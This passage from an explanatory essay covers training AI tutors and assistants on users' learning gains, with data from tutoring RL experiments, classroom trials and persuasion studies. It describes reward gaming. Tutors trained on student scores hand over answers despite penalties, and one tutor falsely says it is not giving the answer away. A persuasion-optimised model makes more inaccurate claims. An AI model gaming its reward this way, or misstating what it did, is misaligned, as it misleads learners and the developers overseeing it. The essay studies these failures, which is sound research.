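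The Taipei platform recorded every code edit, submission and chatbot message with the time, and researchers received only de-identified data. A record of someone's beliefs could be far more sensitive than their Python exercises. It might include what they think is wrong with their health, which conspiracy theories they find plausible and which arguments change their mind. An advertiser, a political campaign or the company that runs the assistant could exploit this information. A reward for curiosity about the user, like the one Wan and colleagues tested, would encourage an assistant to draw out more of it.

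Training on accuracy gain doesn't require keeping such a record. A developer could compute the score for a reply and then delete the user's answers. But the Taipei system made better starting estimates because it kept records from earlier modules, so deleting everything would make those estimates somewhat less accurate.

### Which beliefs to measure

In the Taipei course, the syllabus determined what to measure. The course had ten modules, each with 40 problems that software could check, and an exam on the same material. Ordinary conversations have no syllabus. Suppose a user asks why their knee hurts after running. The reply may affect what they believe about the cause, whether they can keep running, whether they should see a doctor and whether a painkiller is safe with the tablets they already take. A developer who tests only the belief about the cause could give full reward to a reply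 that leaves the user wrong about the painkiller.

Test questions written from the claims in the reply would cover only what the assistant mentioned, so a missing warning about the painkiller would not affect the score. Questions written from the user's request would also miss the warning, since the user asked only about their knee. A doctor could write a better list, but would have to tailor it to the user, because the painkiller question matters only to someone who takes other tablets.

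The third premise therefore holds fairly well in a course, where the questions are known and a tutor can correct its estimates as the student works. In open conversation, even a developer who could read a user's probabilities perfectly would still have to choose which questions to measure them on. Experts could choose these questions in advance for common requests with clear stakes, such as those about a widely used medicine. The developer could then measure learning from those conversations much as a school does, but most other conversations would still have no agreed test.

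## Tutors trained on their students' test results

School subjects have agreed tests, so tutoring is where researchers have come closest to rewarding a language model for what its user learns. The tutor and a student work on a problem with a known answer, and the developer rewards the tutor according to how well the student does afterwards. The main difficulty is that a student can give the right answer without having learned how to find it.

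### Being told and learning

Suppose a student has to add up the prime factors of 85,085. The number is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, so the answer is 53. If the student gives 53 a 25% chance and becomes certain when the tutor states it, the accuracy gain is 2 bits, the most any explanation could achieve on this question. But the teacher set the exercise to teach a method, and a student who has only heard the answer may be no better at solving the same problem for 34,034.

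Experiments with human tutors suggest that telling students what to do can fail badly. In a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton, described by VanLehn et al. (2007), young children learning to assemble a puzzle learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to take the next step. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and asking for a copy, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". In a later study of college students learning about the heart, those who took a larger part in the conversation with their tutor tended to score higher on the test, though abler students may simply talk more.

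Withholding help can also harm learning. A student who can't get past an obstacle may practise for hours without mastering the skill, or give up. In 2007, the education researchers Koedinger and Aleven gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the problem of when to give help and when to withhold it. As *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarises it, both too much and too little help can impair learning, and the right amount depends on the learner's state. Good human tutors give more specific help after a failure and less after a success.

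Approval training tends to make a model help too much. Macina and colleagues point out that this training usually scores one reply at a time, so a question that only helps the student three replies later seems unhelpful when the tutor asks it.

### Testing the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor, called TutorRL in later work. The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose parameters stayed fixed. The two exchanged up to 16 messages about a mathematics problem that the student could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. The student then wrote eight full solutions to the same problem, with the whole conversation in its context.

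Another language model judged whether the tutor had given too much away and whether its messages were brief, natural and respectful. It made each judgement twice, and a dialogue passed only if all four verdicts were favorable. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{solve}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{judge}})$$

where $r_{\text{solve}}$ is the share of the eight solutions that were correct, $r_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the dialogue passed and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

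If a student gets seven of eight solutions right after the tutor gives the answer, and four of eight right after the tutor only guides, then without a penalty, telling earns a reward of 0.875 and guiding earns 0.5. A penalty for telling with a weight of 0.5 lowers its reward to 0.375, so guiding earns more. But on a harder problem, where guiding leads to only two correct solutions, it earns 0.25 and telling earns more. The penalty weight needed to make guiding worthwhile therefore varies by problem.

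The researchers trained tutors with different weights and tested them on 500 new problems. The rise in solve rate is the student's solve rate after the dialogue minus the rate before it.

| Penalty weight | Rise in solve rate | Dialogues with answer handover |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
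| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Training on the student's results alone tripled the rate of handover. In one dialogue, the tutor opened by working through every case of an equation and announcing the answer. The penalty greatly reduced handover but also lowered the solve rate by 5 to 15 points. These figures don't change smoothly with the penalty's weight, probably because training runs differ by chance.

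At a weight of 1 or more, a dialogue that fails can't receive a reward above zero, so tutors should gain nothing by giving away the answer. Tutors trained this way still gave away the answer in 5% to 18% of test dialogues. A different model judged the test dialogues, and it may have been stricter than the training judge.

Dropping the student's results from the reward didn't solve the problem either. A tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained only on the judge's verdicts gave away the answer in 3.4% of dialogues, but the solve rate rose by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. *PEARL* (2026) uses a more detailed reward of this kind, in which a judge scores the tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, Socratic guidance and emotional support. Such a reward is still a form of approval, although the judge works from a theory of good teaching.

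The dialogue that the TutorRL paper presents as a good example ends with a wrong answer. In the problem, somebody means to press the $x^2$ key on a calculator, presses the square-root key by mistake and gets 9. They must have entered 81, so the right key would have given 6,561. The tutor leads the student to 81, says that 81 is the answer and that it isn't giving the answer away, and congratulates the student on working it out alone. The student's test results would have counted against this dialogue, but the judge's instructions covered only the tutor's style and whether it gave the answer away, not whether it was right.

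The larger weakness is in the test itself, because a student that can reread the tutor's solution while answering the same question can copy it without learning. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a better measure would be a later test of whether the student can transfer what it learned.

### A new problem and the student's own notes

For EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues, whose team overlaps with TutorRL's, switched to a near-transfer test, in which the student has to solve a new problem by the same method. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro create the new problems by rewriting existing ones with different numbers or a different story. The model then solved its own version in a fresh conversation, and the team kept the problem only if the two answers matched. They also rejected versions that the student found too easy, or much easier or harder than the original. The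 final set has 8,671 pairs of problems, including the one about 85,085 and 34,034.

The second change was to mask the tutor's messages before the test. The software replaced each one with "(hidden)", so the student could see only its own side of the conversation. If the tutor explained the method and the student replied "OK", the student would have no record of the method during the test.

The student, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted the new problem 16 times without any lesson and 16 times after it. If $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the shares it got right, the learning gain is

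$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

A student that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 has a gain of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, a quarter of the improvement that was possible. The division keeps tutors from earning less just because the student already knew a lot. If the student does worse after the lesson, the gain is the drop in score, undivided.

The third change replaced TutorRL's adjustable penalty with two gates. A judge read each dialogue. If the dialogue failed either gate, the tutor received a reward of –0.2 however well the student had done. If it passed both, the reward was the learning gain, which the software reduced when the tutor's messages or hidden reasoning ran too long.

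A dialogue failed the correctness gate if the tutor stated something false, rejected a correct step or left a student's mistake uncorrected, so the calculator dialogue would have failed. The gate mattered because the tutor had to solve each problem without seeing the reference solution. A dialogue also failed this gate if the tutor dictated sentences for the student to repeat, which would have let the tutor's words past the mask.

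The other gate prohibited handing over the answer. The tutor could not state the final answer before the student did, name the key method before the student had tried something, or leave the student only arithmetic to do. The same rules applied to hints phrased as questions, so asking "what do you get when you factor out x?" counted as telling the student to factor out x. But the tutor could name a method after the student had made an attempt, or demonstrate it on a different example.

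By these standards, TutorRL handed over the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the untrained model it started from. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured 29% for the same untrained model, so the two papers' handover rates aren't comparable.

### When telling and teaching earn the same

Macina and colleagues expected the new test to remove the incentive to tell. They trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor with the full method and three more with one part missing from each, to check what each part contributed. They tested all four on 494 new problems with the masked near-transfer test. The last column shows how often a separate model, trained to score teaching quality, rated the tutor's next message higher than the one a human teacher had written in MathDial, a collection of tutoring dialogues.

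| Version | Learning gain | Answer handover | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Without the near-transfer test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Removing the gates roughly doubled handover but barely changed the learning gain. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains, 0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27, overlap almost entirely, while those for handover are more than 20 points apart. A developer who looked only at the reward could not have told which tutor usually gave away the solution.

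The likely reason is that masking removes the tutor's words but not the student's copy of them. If the tutor lays out a solution and the student restates it, the restatement remains as notes, which the student model could use about as well as notes it had worked out itself. Handing over the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it.

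Guiding matters because research shows that people, like the children with the puzzle, learn less when somebody does the work for them. This student model does equally well either way, so a reward based only on its test results can't favour guiding over doing the work. The developers had to add a judge's verdict on how the tutor behaved, which makes EDUARDO's reward depend partly on learning and partly on approval.

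The near-transfer test did reduce handover. When the gates and masking were kept but the student was tested on the original problem, handover was 47%, because a student that copied the answer could reuse it on the test. The effect of masking is harder to determine. The tutor trained without it used so much hidden reasoning that 27% of its messages reached the student empty and 40% of dialogues ended early. Its 13% handover rate is misleadingly low because an empty message can't contain the answer.

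The team trained each version only once, using one size of model. The confidence intervals account for variation from the choice of test problems, but not from repeating the training. A 30-point difference in handover is unlikely to be luck, but some of the smaller differences could be.

The learning gain was also a poor way to rank other tutors. An untrained 14-billion-parameter model gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues and still achieved a gain of 0.19, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it away in 5% and achieved 0.21. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts during the lesson, and they therefore base their claims about teaching quality on outside benchmarks. A student that worked on the first problem without a tutor would have been a useful comparison.

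### Results on outside benchmarks

The team trained tutors of four sizes with identical settings. The table shows how often the scoring model preferred each tutor's message to the human teacher's, before and after training, on MathDial and on Eedi, another collection of tutoring dialogues.

| Parameters | MathDial | Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30% → 78% | 39% → 72% |
| 9 billion | 38% → 82% | 57% → 78% |
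| 14 billion | 70% → 71% | 66% → 67% |
| 27 billion | 82% → 89% | 84% → 82% |

The two smallest tutors improved a lot, the largest improved on one collection, and the 14-billion-parameter tutor hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have little to do with teaching. Before training, 70% of the 4-billion-parameter model's messages in the training environment were empty because its reasoning had used up the available space. Training reduced this to 4%.

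On MathTutorBench, a wider set of tests of diagnosing mistakes and teaching, the 27-billion-parameter EDUARDO scored 0.79, against 0.80 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. EDUARDO's training didn't weaken its own ability to solve problems, which is an advantage over training on example dialogues. In the TutorRL experiments, training on example dialogues lowered a tutor's score on a standard mathematics test from 75.4% to 66.0%.

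Zhang, Ross and colleagues object in *When Help is Unhelpful* that most tutoring benchmarks reward behaviors such as withholding the answer without checking whether they suit the moment. Their benchmark, TutorMoments, starts from real tutoring sessions and has the AI tutor take over. Ai2, the research institute that released it, describes good tutoring as a judgement about what a particular student needs on a particular problem. EDUARDO's handover gate leaves less room for that judgement because it never lets the tutor give the final answer first, even to a student who is badly stuck.

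EDUARDO nevertheless did well on this benchmark. Another model scored each tutor from 0 to 1 on scaffolding (support that lets the student do the work), rigour and avoiding too much help. Macina and colleagues ran the test twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that described the scoring criteria.

| Tutor and prompt | Scaffolding | Rigour | Avoiding too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
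| Untrained 27-billion model, plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| EDUARDO, plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Untrained 27-billion model, with criteria | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO, with criteria | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with criteria | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO had the best scores for scaffolding and for avoiding too much help, and was second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on rigour. But adding the criteria to the prompt improved the untrained model about as much as training had. With the criteria, the untrained model beat the plain-prompted EDUARDO on two of the three measures. Claude, which had no special training from the team, did far better than EDUARDO on rigour when its prompt included the criteria.

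So a developer who can describe good teaching to a strong model may not need to train it on learning gains. Training with a learning reward is attractive because it could reveal what works without such a description. EDUARDO also used fewer hidden reasoning tokens than Claude under the plain prompt, about 155 per message compared with 369, although its reward had penalised long reasoning.

### What the tutor started and stopped doing

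To see what EDUARDO had learned from the reward, Macina and colleagues used a model to sort the tutors' messages in TutorMoments into 13 types of teaching move. They compared the 27-billion-parameter tutor before and after training, using the plain prompt both times.

| Move | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
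| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Encouragement | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one session, a student had to decide which of two sequences was arithmetic. One added 2 each time and the other doubled. The untrained model explained the difference itself, and the student replied "Okay". EDUARDO asked what the key difference was, and the student explained that one sequence adds and the other multiplies.

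The gates account for most of the fall in explaining and supplying answers. The rise in asking for justification is more interesting because the reward has no term for it. The tutor could have avoided giving answers by offering hints or analogies, but the student takes only its own words into the test, so a question that makes it write out its reasoning gives it better notes. Macina and colleagues treat this as a strategy found through training.

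During training, however, the tutor was told that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words, and the judge's instructions listed guiding questions as acceptable. The reward may have strengthened a habit the instructions had already suggested.

Prompts to work independently disappeared, even though the method was meant to build independence. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that the student can eventually manage alone, but the benefit takes several problems to appear. EDUARDO's lessons covered one problem and ended with a test, so time the student spent alone brought no reward. A reward for learning can train out useful teaching if the benefit arrives after the test. The Air Force Academy found the same timing problem with its professors' ratings and exams.

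Encouragement stayed rare for a different reason. It was already rare in the untrained model, and the tutor earned no reward for offering more. A discouraged child may not attempt the next problem, but a student model will do so with or without encouragement. Macina and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for emotional support, which would require another judgement of what good support looks like.

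Longer lessons with a test after several problems might bring back independent work, but they would make the tutor harder to train. Both TutorRL and EDUARDO give one score to an entire dialogue, which doesn't show which message helped, so training requires comparing many dialogues about the same problem. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes scoring each message instead, for instance by a model's prediction that the student's next answer will be correct. These immediate scores are easier to learn from than delayed test results, which are noisier, but they are also easier to game and further from what the developer wants.

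### A student that does not learn

In both systems, the student's parameters never change. A person who learns to factor numbers retains something after the lesson, but Llama's improvement exists only in the text of the conversation, and deleting that text would erase it. The masked test therefore measures whether the tutor helped a model write useful notes, which may or may not be what helps a person remember.

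This student's advantage over a model that plays a confused child is that its mistakes are its own, and it can't stop making them when prompted. But it is only one small model, and it doesn't get tired, forget last week's lesson or carry a misconception from an earlier school year. Macina and colleagues warn that a tutor could adapt to its particular weaknesses. *StudentSim* instead builds a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners from that learner's records.

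EDUARDO and TutorRL used only mathematics problems for training. In mathematics, software can check an answer, and a developer can produce a similar problem by changing the numbers. It is much less clear what would count as a near-transfer version of a history essay or of a question about whether two medicines interact.

No human learner took part in either experiment. This is common in the field. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* examined 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that 10 had measured what people learned and only one had tested whether the learning transferred or lasted.

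## What trials with human learners show

In several large randomised trials, people learned with an AI assistant and then took a test without it. These trials help show whether a developer could measure learning well enough to reward it. Most report effects in standard deviations (SD), as the Taipei trial did.

### Practice scores and exam scores

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each mathematics session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot running GPT-4. The third had the same model with safeguards. It was told to give hints instead of answers, and it was given teachers' advice about each problem.

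| | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only | Students' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | Did not think they had learned less |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same | Thought they had done better on the exam |

The safeguards prevented the harm but did not help students learn more than their books did. A developer who rewarded practice scores would have ranked both chatbots far above the books. Students' opinions wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because the students misjudged their learning much as the Harvard physics students did after a polished lecture. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) cites the Turkish result as a reason to test people only after the assistant is taken away.

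### From the same question to the next topic

Testing students without the assistant isn't enough to measure learning if the test repeats a question the assistant has just discussed with them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. The students used Eedi, a mathematics website, for seven weeks. When students got the first question in a unit wrong, one group saw a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that mistake, and the other chatted with a tutor. The software chose at random for each session whether the tutor was a human or LearnLM.

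The researchers compared success at three points after the help:

| What the student had to answer | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students who chatted with LearnLM outscored those who saw hints by 28 points on the repeated question but by only 10 points on the next topic. Much of the 28-point lead probably came from students reaching the answer during the chat, so a reward based on the repeated question would overstate what they could use later.

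LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors appeared only on the next topic. The 95% interval runs from –1.4 to 12.4 points, so the human tutors could still have had a small advantage. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

A human tutor also checked every message LearnLM drafted, and could edit or replace it before the student saw it. The tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts with at most one or two characters changed. They most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. The result therefore reflects the combined work of the model and the tutors. LearnLM had also received the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, which a general assistant would have to work out.

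### Giving a tutor to whole classes

Those students got a tutor automatically whenever they made a mistake. Larger trials have tested what happens when schools and universities provide an assistant and leave its use up to teachers and students.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial by Google and its partner Fab AI at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. In half the classrooms, teachers used Gemini's tutoring mode for about half their mathematics lessons over eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. The other teachers received the same training but taught as usual. An outside company wrote and ran the tests.

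The classes with Gemini finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The interval is wide because students in a class share a teacher, so the trial compared 48 classrooms rather than 1,763 independent students. The trial also tested Gemini together with pair work, lesson planning and discussion, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from Gemini.

Stronger students gained more. According to the trial's estimates, a student who started 1 SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started 1 SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. A developer who rewarded an assistant for average learning gains would count this as a success, even though it widened the gap between students.

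*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year study of remedial mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly assigned some grades within each school to practise on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial sessions, which often included other practice software. On a standard mathematics test, the Khanmigo grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year than the other grades. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier research would predict about the same gain from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

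Students rarely used the tutor. The median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and messaged it in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students didn't send noticeably more messages.

*Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same problem in two trials of an AI reading tutor for younger children. Nearly half of the children who were supposed to use it alone never did, even though their schools had set aside time for it. Adding a human helper increased use by a few minutes a week but did not raise achievement.

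A reward based on learning can cover only the conversations that take place. An assistant could teach very well in each one and still make little difference to a school if students seldom use it. Rewarding approval as well may be justified, because people are more likely to go back to an assistant they like.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 students, to offer an AI study assistant or to teach as usual. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the assistant. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5% level. Students with access also took part less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes.

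Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that the assistant can hardly have caused this loss, because only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it. If they accounted for the whole loss, they would have lost about 2.5 SD on average, which isn't believable. With only 30 instructors, differences in teaching or grading could also have affected the result. A course grade is also not a test of what a student can do alone.

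The trial provides little evidence about tutoring because the assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had its tutoring mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

A trial in which instructors designed the AI tools had a better result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams and compared each class's results with those from before the trial. Students in the classes with AI improved by 0.32 standard deviations more than the others (interval 0.06 to 0.59).

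### One model, several designs

These trials differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered. A cleaner test gives every student the same model and changes only how it teaches. *AI Cosmos* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University, does this with students preparing for the Chinese bar exam.

One group studied with a plain assistant, and another used the same model instructed to act as an expert tutor. The third used AI Cosmos, a system that puts the student in a scenario with several AI characters, each playing a role such as explainer or mentor. The team tested everyone before and after studying, using different questions of similar difficulty. About four weeks later, it gave a new test to 18 randomly chosen students from each group.

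| | Gain straight after, 37 per group | Gain after four weeks, 18 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 15.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Told to act as a tutor | 18.5 points | 16.8 points |
| AI Cosmos | 22.8 points | 18.9 points |

Immediately after the lesson, the AI Cosmos group had gained 7.0 points more than the plain assistant's group. Adjusting for starting scores reduced the lead to 4.5 points, which was still statistically significant. The instruction to act as a tutor made no significant difference. Students in the three groups wrote about the same amount in total, but the AI Cosmos group spread it over 1.7 times as many turns.

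The team assigned 131 students but excluded 20 who barely engaged. This weakens the comparison, because if a system's weakest students gave up out of boredom, excluding them would make that system look better.

Other trials also suggest that design matters, but their results differ on which design is best. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) built an AI tutor for a Harvard physics course and compared it with the kind of active class that had outperformed the polished lecture. On an immediate test, students had gained about twice as much from the tutor, in less time.

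In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an economics exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD compared with a textbook alone, and students did better with unrestricted access than when they had to read on their own first. An assistant should therefore not always hold back, though the Turkish trial might suggest it should. The students earned money for good exam results, which may have kept them from using the tutor to avoid the work.

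If the right amount of help depends on the students and what they have at stake, a fixed rule such as "never give the answer" will sometimes be wrong, which is a reason to reward the result of a lesson instead of its style. EDUARDO's developers needed rules about style partly because their simulated student did about as well whether or not the tutor did the work. The Turkish students' results did depend on whether the tutor did the work.

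### What people remember later

A reward calculated at the end of a chat can't reflect how much the user later forgets. Suppose a student would score 50% on a topic without a lesson. An easy explanation raises the score to 90% straight afterwards, but it falls to 60% a month later. A more demanding lesson raises it to 80%, and the student still scores 75% after a month. The easy explanation does better on the immediate test, but after a month its gain is 10 points, compared with 25 for the demanding lesson.

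The bar-exam trial is one of the few that could have detected such a reversal, and it didn't find one. The three groups stayed in the same order, and the AI Cosmos group led the plain-assistant group by 4.2 points, but none of the differences between groups was significant by then. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 136 students per group, and the trial had 18, so the result is compatible with either a lasting advantage or none.

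*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate signs of progress with scores on a test a week later, in the same school district as the Khanmigo trial. Some students had an AI tutor while they practised mathematics, and some had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Students who made a mistake were more likely to get their next attempt right if they had the tutor. The three-in-a-row rule led more students to reach that standard but did not by itself improve their scores a week later. Combining the rule with the tutor gave the most encouraging results on the later test, but these were only marginally significant.

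A correct next attempt and three right answers in a row are attractive rewards because software can record them within minutes. In this trial, a developer could have made either one more common without much effect on what students knew a week later.

Delayed tests have their own problems. During the month, students attend other lessons, read, talk to friends and perhaps use another chatbot, all of which affects their scores. Some never come back for the test. The AI Cosmos team also ran a programming study over several sessions, and only 54 of the 140 students it recruited finished.

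### Ranking tutors by what people learn

To use learning as a reward, a developer has to tell better lessons from worse ones, which is harder than showing that lessons help. Northcutt and colleagues tested this by recruiting 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, to prepare for the GRE, an exam that many US graduate schools use for admissions. Participants took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test with 27 different questions. Former GRE question writers wrote new questions, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. The AI tutors never had access to the second test.

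After adjustment for starting scores, people with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more than people who watched videos. Across the whole exam, AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent, with human tutoring 0.6 points ahead. No group practised alone for the hour, so some of the gain may have come from answering questions rather than from tutoring.

Northcutt and colleagues also had 51 expert tutors compare the lesson plans and practice problems that the models wrote. The experts had clear preferences, yet some models that scored poorly for teaching quality produced gains about as large as human tutors did. Expert approval may be a poor guide to learning, which would be a problem for tutors trained on a judge's opinion, or the study may have been too small to show which tutors taught better. The 13 AI tutors shared about 2,100 sessions, or roughly 160 each, so each tutor's average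 gain has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

The size of the problem follows from the spread of the results. Individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ points between two tutors at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 16.4^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{4{,}200}{d^2}$$

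students per tutor. Detecting a six-point benefit takes about 120 students per group, which is well within reach. Detecting a one-point difference between two versions of a tutor takes about 4,200 per group.

### Reinforcement learning on real students

Researchers used reinforcement learning to teach people long before chatbots existed, mostly to decide what a student should do next. In *Where's the Reward?* (2019), Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed the experiments that compared these systems with simpler ways of ordering lessons. In over half of the experiments, students taught by reinforcement learning did significantly better.

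The method succeeded mostly in narrow tasks such as memorising pairs of words, where psychologists already had good models of how people learn and forget. It did much worse at ordering topics that build on one another, where those models are weaker. *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same summary of the review's main conclusion, that reinforcement learning worked best when psychological theory constrained it. The Taipei trial fits this pattern, because its designers wrote the formula for learning by hand and let the software choose only among four levels of difficulty.

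Doroudi and his co-authors also found it useful to check a teaching strategy against several models of the student before trying it on people. A strategy that works on only one model may succeed only because of that model's errors. Developers of AI tutors could take the same precaution by training or testing with several simulated students.

These trials don't guarantee that the approach will work for a language model, which has to choose every word. A system that picks the next exercise from a short list can learn from a few thousand students because it tries each option many times. Two conversations with a chatbot are almost never the same, so the developer has to work out which of thousands of differences helped people learn.

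### Why training on people is slow and costly

The trials of AI assistants described here show that learning can be measured and that an assistant's design can change how much people learn. None of them tested an assistant that had been trained on how much people learned. Finding out whether rewarding learning produces a better assistant than rewarding approval would require training one assistant on each reward and giving both to students.

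One obstacle is the time it takes to measure learning. A rater can compare two answers in minutes, while a GRE session with both tests took about two and a half hours. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 requests, so one such session per request would take around 80,000 hours of students' time. GRPO uses several attempts at each request, and with eight attempts the total would be more than 600,000 hours. A large AI company could pay for that, but it would be very expensive for training on a single exam.

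Those attempts would also have to involve different people. EDUARDO's software could reset its simulated student and teach it the same problem again, so any difference in the result came from the lesson or from chance. A person who has learned to factor a number can't unlearn it for the next attempt. If eight students each receive a different lesson, the best result may be due to the student's ability rather than the lesson.

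Waiting for a delayed test would slow the process much further. Reinforcement learning improves a model in many small updates, each based on conversations with the latest version. If each of 100 updates had to wait a month for test results, training would take more than eight years. Northcutt and colleagues say they didn't test retention partly because AI is progressing so quickly that the tutors could be out of date before the results appeared. In the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced the model after six weeks.

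Training also requires a model to try things that may not work. A bad lesson wastes only a little computing time if the student is simulated, but a real student loses an hour and may come away with a misconception. In the UK trial, tutors prevented this by checking every message. Doing the same during training would add to the cost, and the developer would never find out how students would have responded to the messages the tutors replaced.

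The most practical shortcut is to follow the approach of InstructGPT's reward model and train a model to predict learning gains from records of real lessons. Northcutt and colleagues have published data from their study, including more than 175,000 messages between students and AI tutors. But those lessons ended with an immediate test, so a model trained on them could not predict how much students later forget.

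## How a model could raise the score without informing the user

Researchers studying persuasion rather than teaching have already trained a model to predict how much a conversation will change someone's opinion. When they used its predictions to choose an AI's replies, the AI changed people's minds more and made more false claims. This is a warning about the fourth premise of the case for replacement, that a reward for information survives optimisation. The premise holds only if a model that learns to score highly also learns to inform people.

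### Choosing replies that change minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

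The models received one of eight instructions at random. Those told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values shifted opinions less than either of these groups. On average, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points.

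A language model with web search checked 466,769 of the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But the instruction that worked best made the most persuasive models much less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
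| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The part of the study closest to a learning reward used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted belief change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change beliefs most. With Meta's Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The drop in accuracy is small, but the software could only pick from replies the model would already have written. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it could cause a larger drop.

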